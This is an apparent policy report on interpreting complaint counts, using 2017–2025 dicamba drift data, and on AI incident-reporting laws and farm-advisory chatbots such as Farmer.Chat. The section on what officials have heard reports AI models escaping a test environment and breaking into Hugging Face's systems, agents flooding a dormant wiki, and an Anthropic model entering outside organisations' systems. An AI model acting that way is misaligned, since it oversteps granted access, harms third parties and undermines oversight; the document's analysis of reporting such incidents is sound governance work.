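Brown, Pérez-Sierra and colleagues (2020), in *The role of passive surveillance and citizen science in plant health*, use a similar breakdown for chance sightings of plant pests. They also explain why a count of sightings means little without the number of places inspected. If people report 100 sightings after inspecting 1,000 places, the pest is in about 10 per cent of them. If they inspected 100,000 places, it is in about 0.1 per cent.

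For dicamba in 2017, it is possible to compare the complaints with a separate estimate of damage:

*3,600,000 damaged acres ÷ 2,708 complaints ≈ 1,330 acres per complaint*

A regulator who assumed that each complaint stood for one 100-acre field would have estimated about 271,000 damaged acres, a thirteenth of the scientists' figure. The ratio of 1,330 damaged acres per complaint doesn't describe a typical complainant's losses, because some complaints concerned other crops or trees, and many farmers with damaged soybeans never complained.

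Several people have tried to estimate the chance of reporting directly.

| Source of the estimate | Share reported | Reported to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa field agronomists, 2018 | Under 25% of dicamba cases | The state |
| Indiana state chemist's office, 2017 | About 10% of affected farmers | The state |
| EPA's comparison with a 2018 survey of soybean growers | About 4% of incidents | EPA |
| Survey of Midwestern specialty growers, 2019 and 2020 | 6% of growers | Not specified |

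The last two figures come from EPA's *Dicamba 2021 Report on Dicamba Incidents*. In 2020 the agency compared its records with a survey by the US Department of Agriculture and found about one report to EPA for every 25 incidents in the survey. That share may be lower than the others partly because a complaint to a state doesn't always reach EPA. If the Indiana estimate and EPA's both held for the same incidents, only four in ten complaints to states would have reached EPA.

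If one in 25 incidents was reported, the 3,500 reports from 2021 would represent 87,500 incidents. EPA said it had no evidence that under-reporting had changed since the earlier comparison, but that is weaker than evidence that it had stayed the same.

The 6 per cent is harder to interpret. EPA describes it as the share of growers who reported incidents when they found herbicide damage. No-Till Farmer's *EPA Reconsidering Dicamba Use* describes it as the share who reported every event. If the second description is right, other growers reported some of their damage, and underreporting is less severe than EPA's wording suggests.

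The most common reasons growers gave for not reporting were fear of bad relations with neighbours, seeing no benefit in reporting, a belief that offenders faced no meaningful consequences, and not knowing where the spray had come from. These reasons can change. If a state does nothing about one year's complaints, more farmers may decide that reporting is pointless, and the number of complaints will fall the next year even though conditions in the fields have not improved.

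The formula also leaves out mistaken reports. Brown and colleagues describe TreeAlert, a British service for reporting tree diseases, which began as a phone app for ash dieback. Less than 1 per cent of the app's reports led to a confirmed case. The designers replaced it with a website that required a location and three photographs. Fewer people reported at first, but 29 per cent of reports to the website led to a confirmed case. The number of reports alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of both the disease's spread and the service's performance.

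A regulator can estimate the missing chances in several ways, and Brown and colleagues give examples of each from plant health.

- **Survey a random sample as well.** Landowners' reports of acute oak decline, a tree disease, matched its distribution in random surveys across Britain. Reports can therefore show where a problem is, even if they can't show how large it is.
- **Record the places with no problem.** Trained British volunteers sent in more than 10,000 reports on trees over five years, mostly about healthy ones.
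- **Use other reports to measure effort.** Researchers looking for a rare pest, the oak processionary moth, used sightings of native moths to judge how hard people had been looking.

The third method might work for dicamba too. If complaints about other weedkillers held steady while those about dicamba fell, farmers had probably not become less willing to complain.

### Three states in 2018

States could add their own restrictions to EPA's label, and some did after the first bad season. The Ninth Circuit compared three of them.

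| State | Extra restriction in 2018 | Complaints in 2017 | Complaints in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | No spraying after 20 June or above 85°F | 250 | 29 | −88% |
| Arkansas | No spraying from 16 April to 31 October | 986 | 200 | −80% |
| Illinois | None | 245 | 330 | +35% |

The restrictions probably prevented a good deal of damage. For reporting alone to explain the fall in Minnesota's complaints, people there would have to be about a ninth as likely to complain as they were a year earlier. That's hard to believe, especially as Illinois started with almost the same number of complaints and went up. If farmers across the region had grown tired of complaining, or the newspapers had lost interest, complaints should have fallen in Illinois too.

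The totals for the eight largest soybean states support this. Their complaints fell from 1,287 to 1,064, but nearly all of the drop was in Minnesota. The total for the other seven went from 1,037 to 1,035.

The rise in Illinois's complaints also needs adjusting for acreage. Tolerant crops covered about twice as many acres nationally in 2018 as in 2017. If Illinois followed the national trend, its complaints per tolerant acre fell by about 35 per cent. EPA's stricter label may have reduced the damage, or people may have reported a smaller share of it.

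In Arkansas, complaints may have fallen further than the damage did. Ford Baldwin, a weed consultant there, wrote in June 2018 that large acreages of ordinary soybeans in the east of the state were affected "once again". Under the ban, complaining about summer spraying meant accusing a neighbour of breaking the law, and in 2016 an Arkansas farmer was shot dead in an argument over dicamba damage. Fear could have stopped some people from complaining, although a clear ban could equally have encouraged others to do so.

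Damage can also fall because farmers switch to dicamba-tolerant soybeans to protect their crops, even if just as much spray drifts onto their fields. Larry Steckel of the University of Tennessee wrote that many growers had given up on ordinary soybeans because dicamba had repeatedly injured the crop, and seed company executives heard the same from customers. Farmers who switch have no damaged soybeans to report, and anyone who judged the technology by its sales would have counted them as satisfied customers.

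Minnesota's later figures make its restrictions look less decisive. They come from the Minnesota Department of Agriculture's *2026 Dicamba Update* (2026).

| Year | Reports of alleged drift | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 249 | Federal label only |
| 2018 | 51 | State cutoff of 20 June |
| 2019 | 20 | State cutoff of 20 June |
| 2020 | 128 | State cutoff of 20 June |
| 2021 | 304 | Federal cutoff of 30 June |
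| 2022 | 32 | Date and temperature limits agreed with the state |
| 2023 | 15 | Not stated |
| 2024 | 2 | Approvals struck down in February |
| 2025 | 0 | No approved product for spraying over soybeans |

The state counts 51 reports for 2018, whereas the court had 29, possibly because some complaints came in late. Even by the state's count, reports fell 80 per cent from 2017. The rise in 2020 is harder to explain, because the cutoff had not changed since 2018. Dicamba sales in Minnesota peaked in 2020, so heavier use may partly explain it.

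Reports fell again in 2022, when the limits became stricter. The state's soybean growers' association thought a late spring might also have played a part and that users were learning how the chemical moves, according to RFD-TV's *Dicamba complaints are down in Minnesota for several possible reasons*. It also gave different totals, 14 complaints compared with more than 400 the year before. Weather, sales, rules and habits were all changing, so one state's record can't separate their effects. The comparison with Illinois is stronger evidence because both states had the same season.

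### What makers must pass on, and what they can keep others from testing

Section 6(a)(2) of the federal pesticide law requires pesticide makers to submit to EPA any further facts they obtain about a product's unreasonable adverse effects after it is approved. Makers were one source of the agency's 2021 reports, along with states, the public and campaign groups.

Such a duty covers only the reports a maker receives. In July 2021, BASF said it had received eight reports of drift from its dicamba product that season, according to DTN's *Herbicide Injury on the Rise* (2021). EPA's total for the year was about 3,500 reports. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since BASF sold one of three dicamba products and the season was not over when it gave its figure. BASF encouraged farmers to report to it directly, but farmers whose crops were damaged were often not its customers and had little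 reason to call.

By July 2017, Monsanto had received calls from more than a thousand people. It told EPA about the calls, but it also gave its own interpretation, that its product was almost never at fault. A regulator needs the original reports, with enough detail for someone else to diagnose the problem.

Independent tests can find a fault before anyone has to complain, but a product's maker may be able to prevent such tests. Twenty-six scientists who study corn pests protested in a February 2009 statement to EPA that licence agreements for genetically modified seed stopped public scientists from independently researching many important questions. They withheld their names because nearly all of them needed the seed companies' cooperation for their work.

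Their complaint was about seed licences for insect-resistant corn, while the dicamba case involved access to a chemical, but the result was similar. University scientists presented their tests of vapour loss to EPA in July 2017, after farmers had sprayed the new products across millions of acres.

### Reading complaints about AI

Complaints about AI need to be compared with how much it is used, just as dicamba complaints need to be compared with planted acreage, though this is an inference from the dicamba case. If complaints about a chatbot double in the month after an update, the new version may be worse, twice as many people may be using it, or a newspaper may have told users where to complain. The developer can check its logs to see whether use has doubled, but a regulator usually can't. EPA relied on Monsanto's forecast of acreage and was wrong by as much as 10 million acres, so a regulator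 that collects complaints about AI should also ask for actual figures on use.

A survey could estimate what share of failures get reported. Suppose hospitals use an AI tool to write 100,000 patient summaries in a month and send the developer 20 reports of missing drugs. Nurses then check 500 randomly chosen summaries against the charts and find ten with a drug missing, or 2 per cent. That implies about 2,000 omissions in all, of which about 1 per cent were reported. Because the estimate rests on only ten cases, the true number of omissions could easily be half or twice as large. But the hospitals would know that there were many more failures than reports. If reports fell after an update, they could repeat the check to see whether the tool had improved or nurses had stopped reporting.

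AI failures are probably harder to notice and trace to their cause than dicamba damage. Dicamba makes leaves cup in a way that growers learn to recognise, but nothing in an AI's summary shows that it has left out a drug. Specialists therefore matter more for AI than for dicamba. Bradley could turn scattered observations into a national estimate because weed scientists in many states were already visiting fields, and he worked for neither the maker nor the regulator. Hospitals would need somebody in a similar position to pool what their safety officers find.

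The comparison between Minnesota and Illinois was possible because the two states had different rules in the same summer. Developers usually change a model for everyone at once, which rules out such a comparison. A developer could instead introduce a fix in half of the hospitals that use its model first, and have nurses in both halves check the same number of summaries. Complaints alone would be a poor test, because hospitals that knew about the fix might look harder for errors or stop looking.

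Rising use may mislead AI developers, just as sales of dicamba-tolerant seed could mislead anyone judging dicamba. A job applicant might use a chatbot to write applications only because other applicants do, or because an employer's software seems to rank chatbot-written applications higher. The developer would take the applicant for a loyal user, and its figures would not include the people who lost out to such applications.

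EPA's 2016 condition was a good idea with a serious omission. It gave no number for "unacceptable frequencies or levels", so the officials who had approved dicamba also decided afterwards how much damage was too much. A regulator or hospital that approves an AI tool could state in advance what rate of missing drugs would suspend the tool, who outside the developer will measure that rate, and how they will allow for unreported failures.

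## What do AI laws require to be reported, and whose observations do they miss?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require AI companies to report certain failures to officials. All three laws mainly cover severe harm, so they miss most of what frontline users notice. Suppose a nurse sees that an AI tool repeatedly leaves drug allergies out of patient summaries. Colleagues have caught every omission so far, and no patient has been harmed. The hospital bought the tool from a software company, which built it on a large developer's model.

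### What the laws cover

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | How soon | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | The model's provider | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
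| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

In the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is whoever puts a system or model on the market. Here the software company is the provider of the tool, and the developer is the provider of the model. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

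- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the three laws' definitions and notes that the EU's leaves out near misses. *Article 73* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. Providers have two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, ten if somebody dies, and fifteen otherwise.

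That duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems and, in practice, reports under Article 73 too. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA.

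Providers of the largest general-purpose models must already "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident:

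- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of the model causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

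Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives California's threshold for a catastrophic risk as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of New York's act set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition.

Both state laws were still law when Sidhu and colleagues compared them in July 2026. A 2025 federal budget bill originally included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, but the Senate removed it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute.

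### The nurse in Europe

The nurse would probably tell a manager or the hospital's IT desk. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 of the AI Act will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider first and then the authorities. The deployer will also have to tell them if it has reason to think that a system presents a risk. This second duty gives the nurse's observation the best chance of being reported under the Act, because it applies even if nobody has been harmed.

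But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses doesn't include summarising patient records. The tool would probably count as high-risk only if it were also a medical device that needs outside assessment, and the Act's high-risk rules for such devices don't start until August 2028. As adopted in 2024, the Act also leaves the reporting of most injuries from medical devices to separate medical-device rules.

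The provider's own duty to report has a higher threshold. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a misclassification or a significant drop in accuracy may be an incident or malfunction. A missing allergy would seem to fit, but a malfunction becomes a serious incident only when it leads to one of the listed harms, which colleagues prevented in this case. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, so even after an injury the software company could dispute whether the harm was "serious".

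The model's developer might never hear about any of this. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that deployers have reporting duties for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. The hospital therefore has no duty to contact the developer, even if it knows which model the tool uses. The software company might report the problem to the developer, or it might just add an instruction to its tool.

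The nurse can also complain directly to a regulator. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think someone has breached the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. But the complaint has to be about a breach, and a tool can leave out allergies without its provider breaking any rule that applies yet.

### The nurse in the United States

California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, a short description, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The nurse would have no good explanation of why the incident qualifies.

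A tool's omission of a line from a summary probably wouldn't have to be reported even if a patient died of an allergic reaction as a result. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and a tool that makes this kind of error isn't out of its developer's control in any ordinary sense. New York uses the same definition, so the outcome there would be the same.

An older law, on medical devices, might help more. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports from manufacturers, importers and facilities that use the devices, and it accepts voluntary reports from health workers and patients. Gailmard and colleagues recommend reporting AI failures in medical devices through the FDA's existing systems. If the summary tool counts as a device, the nurse can report the missing allergies there without having to describe a catastrophe. But the manufacturer would be the software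 company, so the model's developer would still depend on that company to pass the report on.

Unlike these AI laws, a Chinese regulation from August 2023 requires companies that provide generative AI services to create channels through which users can report problems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes this rule and a second one that requires companies to report illegal content to the government. A nurse in China who noticed a missing allergy could report it to the company, but the second rule wouldn't require the company to tell the government.

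### What officials have heard so far

Public figures on filings are scarce. California has until 1 January 2027 to publish its first report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the listing for the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* shows no report yet. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests. They go to legislators and the governor, and officials may black out what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). LawAI says it is unclear what consequences a report will have.

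In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced this publicly and told the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable under the EU AI Act but warn that future ones may not be.

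The other disclosure concerned a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled with their own messages. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report about it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal threshold, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the harm to property was slight. The agents had been active on the wiki since the spring, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew for weeks before saying anything publicly. The Commission did not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

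OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may have made it easier for OpenAI to file a report. Hennis also points out that, under the code, developers should consider near misses when they reassess risks, although the Act never mentions near misses. But the code covers systemic risks, and missing allergies in one company's tool would probably not count.

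In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had requested information about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and the tests in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

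Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Some argue that its research exemption covers the companies' tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, and that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

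Officials in these cases did something useful when they read the companies' disclosures, found them inadequate and asked for more. But they could ask only because they knew that something had happened, and much of what they knew came from the companies. Anthropic had found its incidents by searching its own transcripts. A developer that had not searched, or had searched the wrong files, would have had nothing to disclose.

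Allergies missing from the summaries are even less likely to be noticed this way, because the developer has no patient charts to compare the summaries with. Automated monitoring also misses many problems inside technology companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

### Mandatory or voluntary?

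Governments could design reporting systems that do more for the nurse. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, health care and pesticides. They conclude that a system can help people learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them, but seldom does both well. A company that expects a fine has good reason not to volunteer what went wrong.

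Mandatory reporting gets information from companies that would rather keep it to themselves. Manufacturers file an estimated 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. In the states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average. Wei and Heim suggest that the duty may have deterred careless practices. As with dicamba, though, complaints can fall without an equal fall in harm.

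A mandate also needs to define precisely what must be reported, because companies look for ways around it. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in the states that closed this loophole. The vague terms in the EU's definition could give AI companies similar ways to avoid reporting.

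Companies object to the cost of reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report, predicts that this cost will be limited, because companies would report only when something goes wrong and regulators can require less paperwork for minor events. That seems right for a single reporting system. But 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates, and AI developers could face similar overlap if every state and sector writes its own rules.

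People who argue for voluntary reporting usually cite aviation. Since 1975, aviation workers have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator. Staff remove names from the reports, and with certain exceptions the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone. NASA also runs a railroad version of the system, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined.

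AI developers may well behave more like the railways. Wei and Heim note that developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and that the industry has almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. But OpenAI filed its report about the wiki even though it may not have had to. It did so under intense public scrutiny, which a fault in hospital summaries might never attract.

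Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events and letting users and other companies report anything else voluntarily. This is a sensible way to begin, but any report from the nurse would be voluntary. Sidhu and colleagues find little work on how to support voluntary reporting, including reporting by people with limited technical knowledge.

### Actual harm or near misses?

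Near misses are far more common than injuries, which is the argument for including them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

The nurse's case shows what a law based on harm can miss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one missing allergy in 300 injures a patient, and that each omission is independent of the others. Then:

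*chance that nobody is injured in 100 omissions = (299/300)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 72 per cent*

The tool could leave out 100 allergies, and its provider would most likely have nothing to report. The omissions may not be independent. If the tool always misses the same drug, the first injury might come very late and several more might follow soon after.

Regulators worry about having too many reports to read. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad reporting criteria can overwhelm an agency with low-priority or inconsistent reports and hide the serious ones. They want regulators to start with severe events and widen the criteria later, as the FDA did with Sentinel, its system for monitoring medical product safety. Wei and Heim add that ordinary product complaints could crowd out reports of safety problems, which is plausible given that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

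That argument is stronger against sending every near miss straight to a regulator than against collecting near misses at all. Wei and Heim describe layered systems in other industries, where local bodies handle most reports and pass on only those with wider lessons. A hospital safety officer could do this for the nurse, much as an extension agent filters complaints about tomato leaves.

The agency would also have to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether the same failure, repeated across many people or deployments, should count once or many times. An official may never think a missing allergy is worth investigating if each one is reported as a separate minor event, but would have a much better reason to read on if the hospital reported a single pattern with 100 examples.

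### Confidential or public?

People report more freely when they don't expect punishment. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A nurse who has relied on a faulty AI summary might well feel the same.

Companies also fear lawsuits. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. Without such protection, a developer's lawyers may advise it not to investigate too closely. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they expect an opponent to use those records in court.

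But confidentiality has drawbacks. Investigators can't ask an anonymous reporter what else was on the chart, and people who were harmed may never learn that the company already knew about the fault. Outsiders can also find what the agency misses. The FDA publishes its reports of drug reactions, and researchers have searched them for patterns. In a separate project called RADAR, academics investigated drug reactions and brought some to light faster than the FDA did alone.

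As a compromise, aviation reporting systems publish reports without the names. This would work reasonably well for the nurse, because other hospitals need to know about the missing allergies but not who the nurse is. It works less well for developers, because only a few companies make the leading models and a description of the failure may identify the company.

California's secrecy is harder to defend than aviation's, because AI developers in California must report whether or not their reports are kept secret. The best argument for secrecy is that companies decide how much detail to include and may be more candid if their reports stay confidential. Even so, the state could publish summaries soon after it receives the reports instead of once a year.

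### Who should receive the reports?

People usually report a problem to the company they dealt with directly. Among consumers in a European Commission poll who had reported a problem with a product, 81 per cent told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a government agency. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that both model developers and the companies that sell AI services should accept users' reports.

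They also recommend opening several channels, since different people see different parts of a failure. Their example of wide coverage is pesticides, where farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all contribute information. Even so, only about one in 25 dicamba incidents reached the EPA, by the agency's comparison. Reporting is much more complete in aviation. One study estimated that airlines, controllers and others reported 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, probably in part because filing such reports is a normal part of their work.

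More reporting channels can also scatter the evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that incident reporting in health care is fragmented and inconsistent because no common framework connects the systems. Two hospitals might report the same missing allergy to different bodies, in different words, and nobody would connect the two reports.

The US Coast Guard runs a national centre that takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the agency responsible. A similar centre for AI could take the nurse's report and work out whether the tool is a medical device, which company sold it and whose model it uses. The nurse would only need to know what was missing from the summaries.

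## What has been learned where farmers and extension workers use AI?

Some extension agents now use AI tools to answer farmers' questions. When a chatbot gives a farmer bad advice, an agent can investigate on the farm and report the problem to the people who run it.

The people who run a farming chatbot usually did not train the model underneath it. Farmer.Chat, a well-documented example, belongs to Digital Green, a non-profit that advises small farmers, and uses models from OpenAI. A report may therefore have to go from the farm to Digital Green and then to OpenAI.

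### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) follows one question through an AI advisory service. A farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones the service and asks in Swahili when to plant beans.

1. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation model puts the text into English.
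3. Another program works out that the question is about beans and depends on the weather, and requests a forecast.
4. The system searches a library of farming guides for passages about planting beans in Kenya.
5. A language model writes an answer from the forecast and those passages.
6. The translation model puts the answer into Swahili, and a speech program reads it aloud.

The farmer hears the answer 5 to 8 seconds after asking. Engineers call the fourth and fifth steps retrieval-augmented generation. This method gives a team more control over the answers farmers get, but the search can still find the wrong passage and the model can still produce fabricated information.

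| Step | What can go wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "Mushroom" ends up as "mosquitoes" | The farmer, because the answer is off the subject |
| Translation into English | "Paddy" becomes "money" | The farmer, for the same reason |
| Weather request | The forecast is for the wrong place | The farmer, perhaps after planting |
| Document search | The guide is out of date or meant for another region | An agronomist |
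| Writing the answer | The model gives the wrong dose | An agronomist or a well-trained agent |
| Translation back | A unit of measurement changes | Someone who can compare both versions |

The first two errors are real errors from Hindi. The translation error occurred when models from Google and Bhashini, the Indian government's language service, misread some spellings of the word for paddy. The other four errors and everything in the last column are inferences.

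Farmers will easily notice if they ask about mushrooms and get an answer about mosquitoes, but they can't tell a wrong dose from a right one by how it sounds. They also hear only the final recording, so they can't tell which step failed. The team that runs the service can keep the text from every step, but it can't see the field. An extension agent could give the team the missing details, such as the farmer's actual words and the state of the plants.

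An app's advice can be useless even when every step works. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm but recommends a spray that costs too much, a problem that would not show in the log.

### Farmer.Chat in 2024 and now

Digital Green launched Farmer.Chat in Kenya in October 2023. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, report its early use in four countries.

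| Country | Users in 2024 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 8,805 | 225,500 |
| India | 6,282 | 45,798 |
| Nigeria | 418 | 3,788 |
| Ethiopia | 105 | 458 |

These queries add up to about 276,000, although the paper also gives a total of more than 300,000.

The service has since grown to over a million users by February 2026, in the same four countries and Brazil, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026). Devex's *AI for agriculture* reports over 10 million queries. By August, India alone had a million users and over three million queries, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*.

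That is about three queries per user in India, compared with about 26 in Kenya in 2024. Many of the million users have probably tried the app only briefly. Also, some of the early Kenyan users were extension agents or lead farmers, who ask questions on behalf of many others.

Extension agents are the users most likely to recognise a wrong answer, so it would be useful to know what share of users they make up. The 2024 paper divides users into agents, lead farmers, other farmers and "agripreneurs", who sell services to farmers, but does not give the size of each group. Rural Voice mentions frontline extension workers among the million Indian users, but does not say how many. In 2024, users with leadership roles who dealt with several farmers a day reported the most value. Some users tried the chatbot's advice on a small part of their own land before trusting it or passing it on.

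### How Digital Green finds and corrects bad answers

Digital Green lets users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, give a star rating, and add a comment. It also logs every conversation. Staff study the logs, look for gaps in the library of documents, and write example answers that the organisation can use to retrain its models.

In 2024, Farmer.Chat answered about three-quarters of its queries. Digital Green had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, sort the unanswered ones by cause:

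- 66 per cent were farming questions that the library didn't cover well enough.
- 23 per cent had nothing to do with farming.
- 11 per cent concerned a crop or product that the service didn't support.

If those shares held for all the Kenyan queries, about 37,000 were farming questions that the library should have been able to answer. Those questions are a very good list of what farmers wanted to know, and T&V never produced anything like it.

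But an unanswered question is the easiest failure to find, because the software can detect when it gives no answer. To find bad answers, Digital Green has another model compare each statement in an answer with the retrieved passages. Nearly 80 per cent of answers scored high on this test. An answer can score high and still be wrong if the retrieved passage is out of date or unsuitable for the farmer's soil. For example, the test can't detect that Kenya's official fertilizer advice lost money, because an answer that repeated the advice would match the document.

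People who know farming have to catch that kind of error. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes Digital Green's review team of four experts, with backgrounds such as extension officer, agronomist and trainer of lead farmers. They mark the mistakes in an answer, add local details such as approved pesticides, and write a corrected version. Two reviewers independently score a fifth of the answers, and they agree more than 90 per cent of the time on doses and application rates. They agree less on matters such as whether to use organic or chemical pest control, where either answer may be reasonable.

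Digital Green then breaks the corrected answers into single facts and uses them to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on new examples. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, working on its own, gave 26 per cent of the facts that the experts considered necessary. After fine-tuning, it gave 50 per cent, which is a large improvement but still only half.

Experts had reviewed over 25,000 answers by March 2026, about one for every 400 of the 10 million queries. Their reviews can cover more than that ratio suggests because a fifth of the question types account for 70 per cent of queries, but the rest still amount to three million queries of less common types. Digital Green chooses what to review by how common a question is, how unfamiliar or ambiguous it is, how low the model's confidence was, and whether a reviewer flagged it before. Farmers' complaints are not among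 these criteria, although according to the 2024 paper, ratings influence which content the organisation improves. A confident wrong answer to an uncommon question could therefore escape review even after a farmer had complained about it.

### Officers who check answers first

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to give extension officers in Ghana a formal role in correcting an AI's advice on pests. The AI drafts the advice, the system checks it against a database of approved pesticides, and an officer in the farmer's area approves or edits it before the farmer sees it. The system records each edit, and the researchers use the edits to improve their instructions to the model and to find gaps in the database.

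The system also stores approved answers and sends them immediately when a new question closely matches an old one, which saves officers work. In a test with 1,240 simulated questions, it reused stored answers for about 60 per cent. But if an officer approves a wrong answer, the system could repeat it in every similar case that follows, and no second officer would have a reason to check it. This is a realistic worry, because several Ugandan plant doctors misdiagnosed the same pest.

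A post on eTrade for all says that in most current systems, agents or other experts check the answers before farmers receive them. The bean farmer's call can't have worked that way, since nobody could check an answer within 8 seconds. Farmer.Chat's experts also review answers afterwards, so they can help later farmers but not the one who asked.

### Satisfied users

Farmer.Chat was one of five services in the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform, a pilot project in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which GIZ, the German development agency, ran with $4 million from the Gates Foundation over two years. The organisers chose four teams from 133 proposals, and a fifth joined at its own expense. Farmers and extension officers came to the early workshops to react to the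 teams' ideas. One lesson was that communication had to go both ways.

The teams also learned from watching people use the services. Digital Green moved from the messaging service Telegram to its own app because typing or recording a question put off new users, who found it easier to tap on pictures. Phone lines were essential for reaching many women and older people. In both countries, the software handled some farmers' languages badly, such as Gikuyu and Bhojpuri.

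To measure satisfaction, the research firm 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers and asked how likely they were to recommend the service, from 0 to 10. The result is a net promoter score:

*net promoter score = percentage answering 9 or 10 − percentage answering 0 to 6*

The services averaged about 60. Other digital services for farmers averaged 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar.

Thirty per cent of these users had a degree or similar qualification, which Collis and colleagues acknowledge is above average. Farmers with less education were more likely to find the information hard to understand, so a sample more typical of small farmers might well have been less satisfied.

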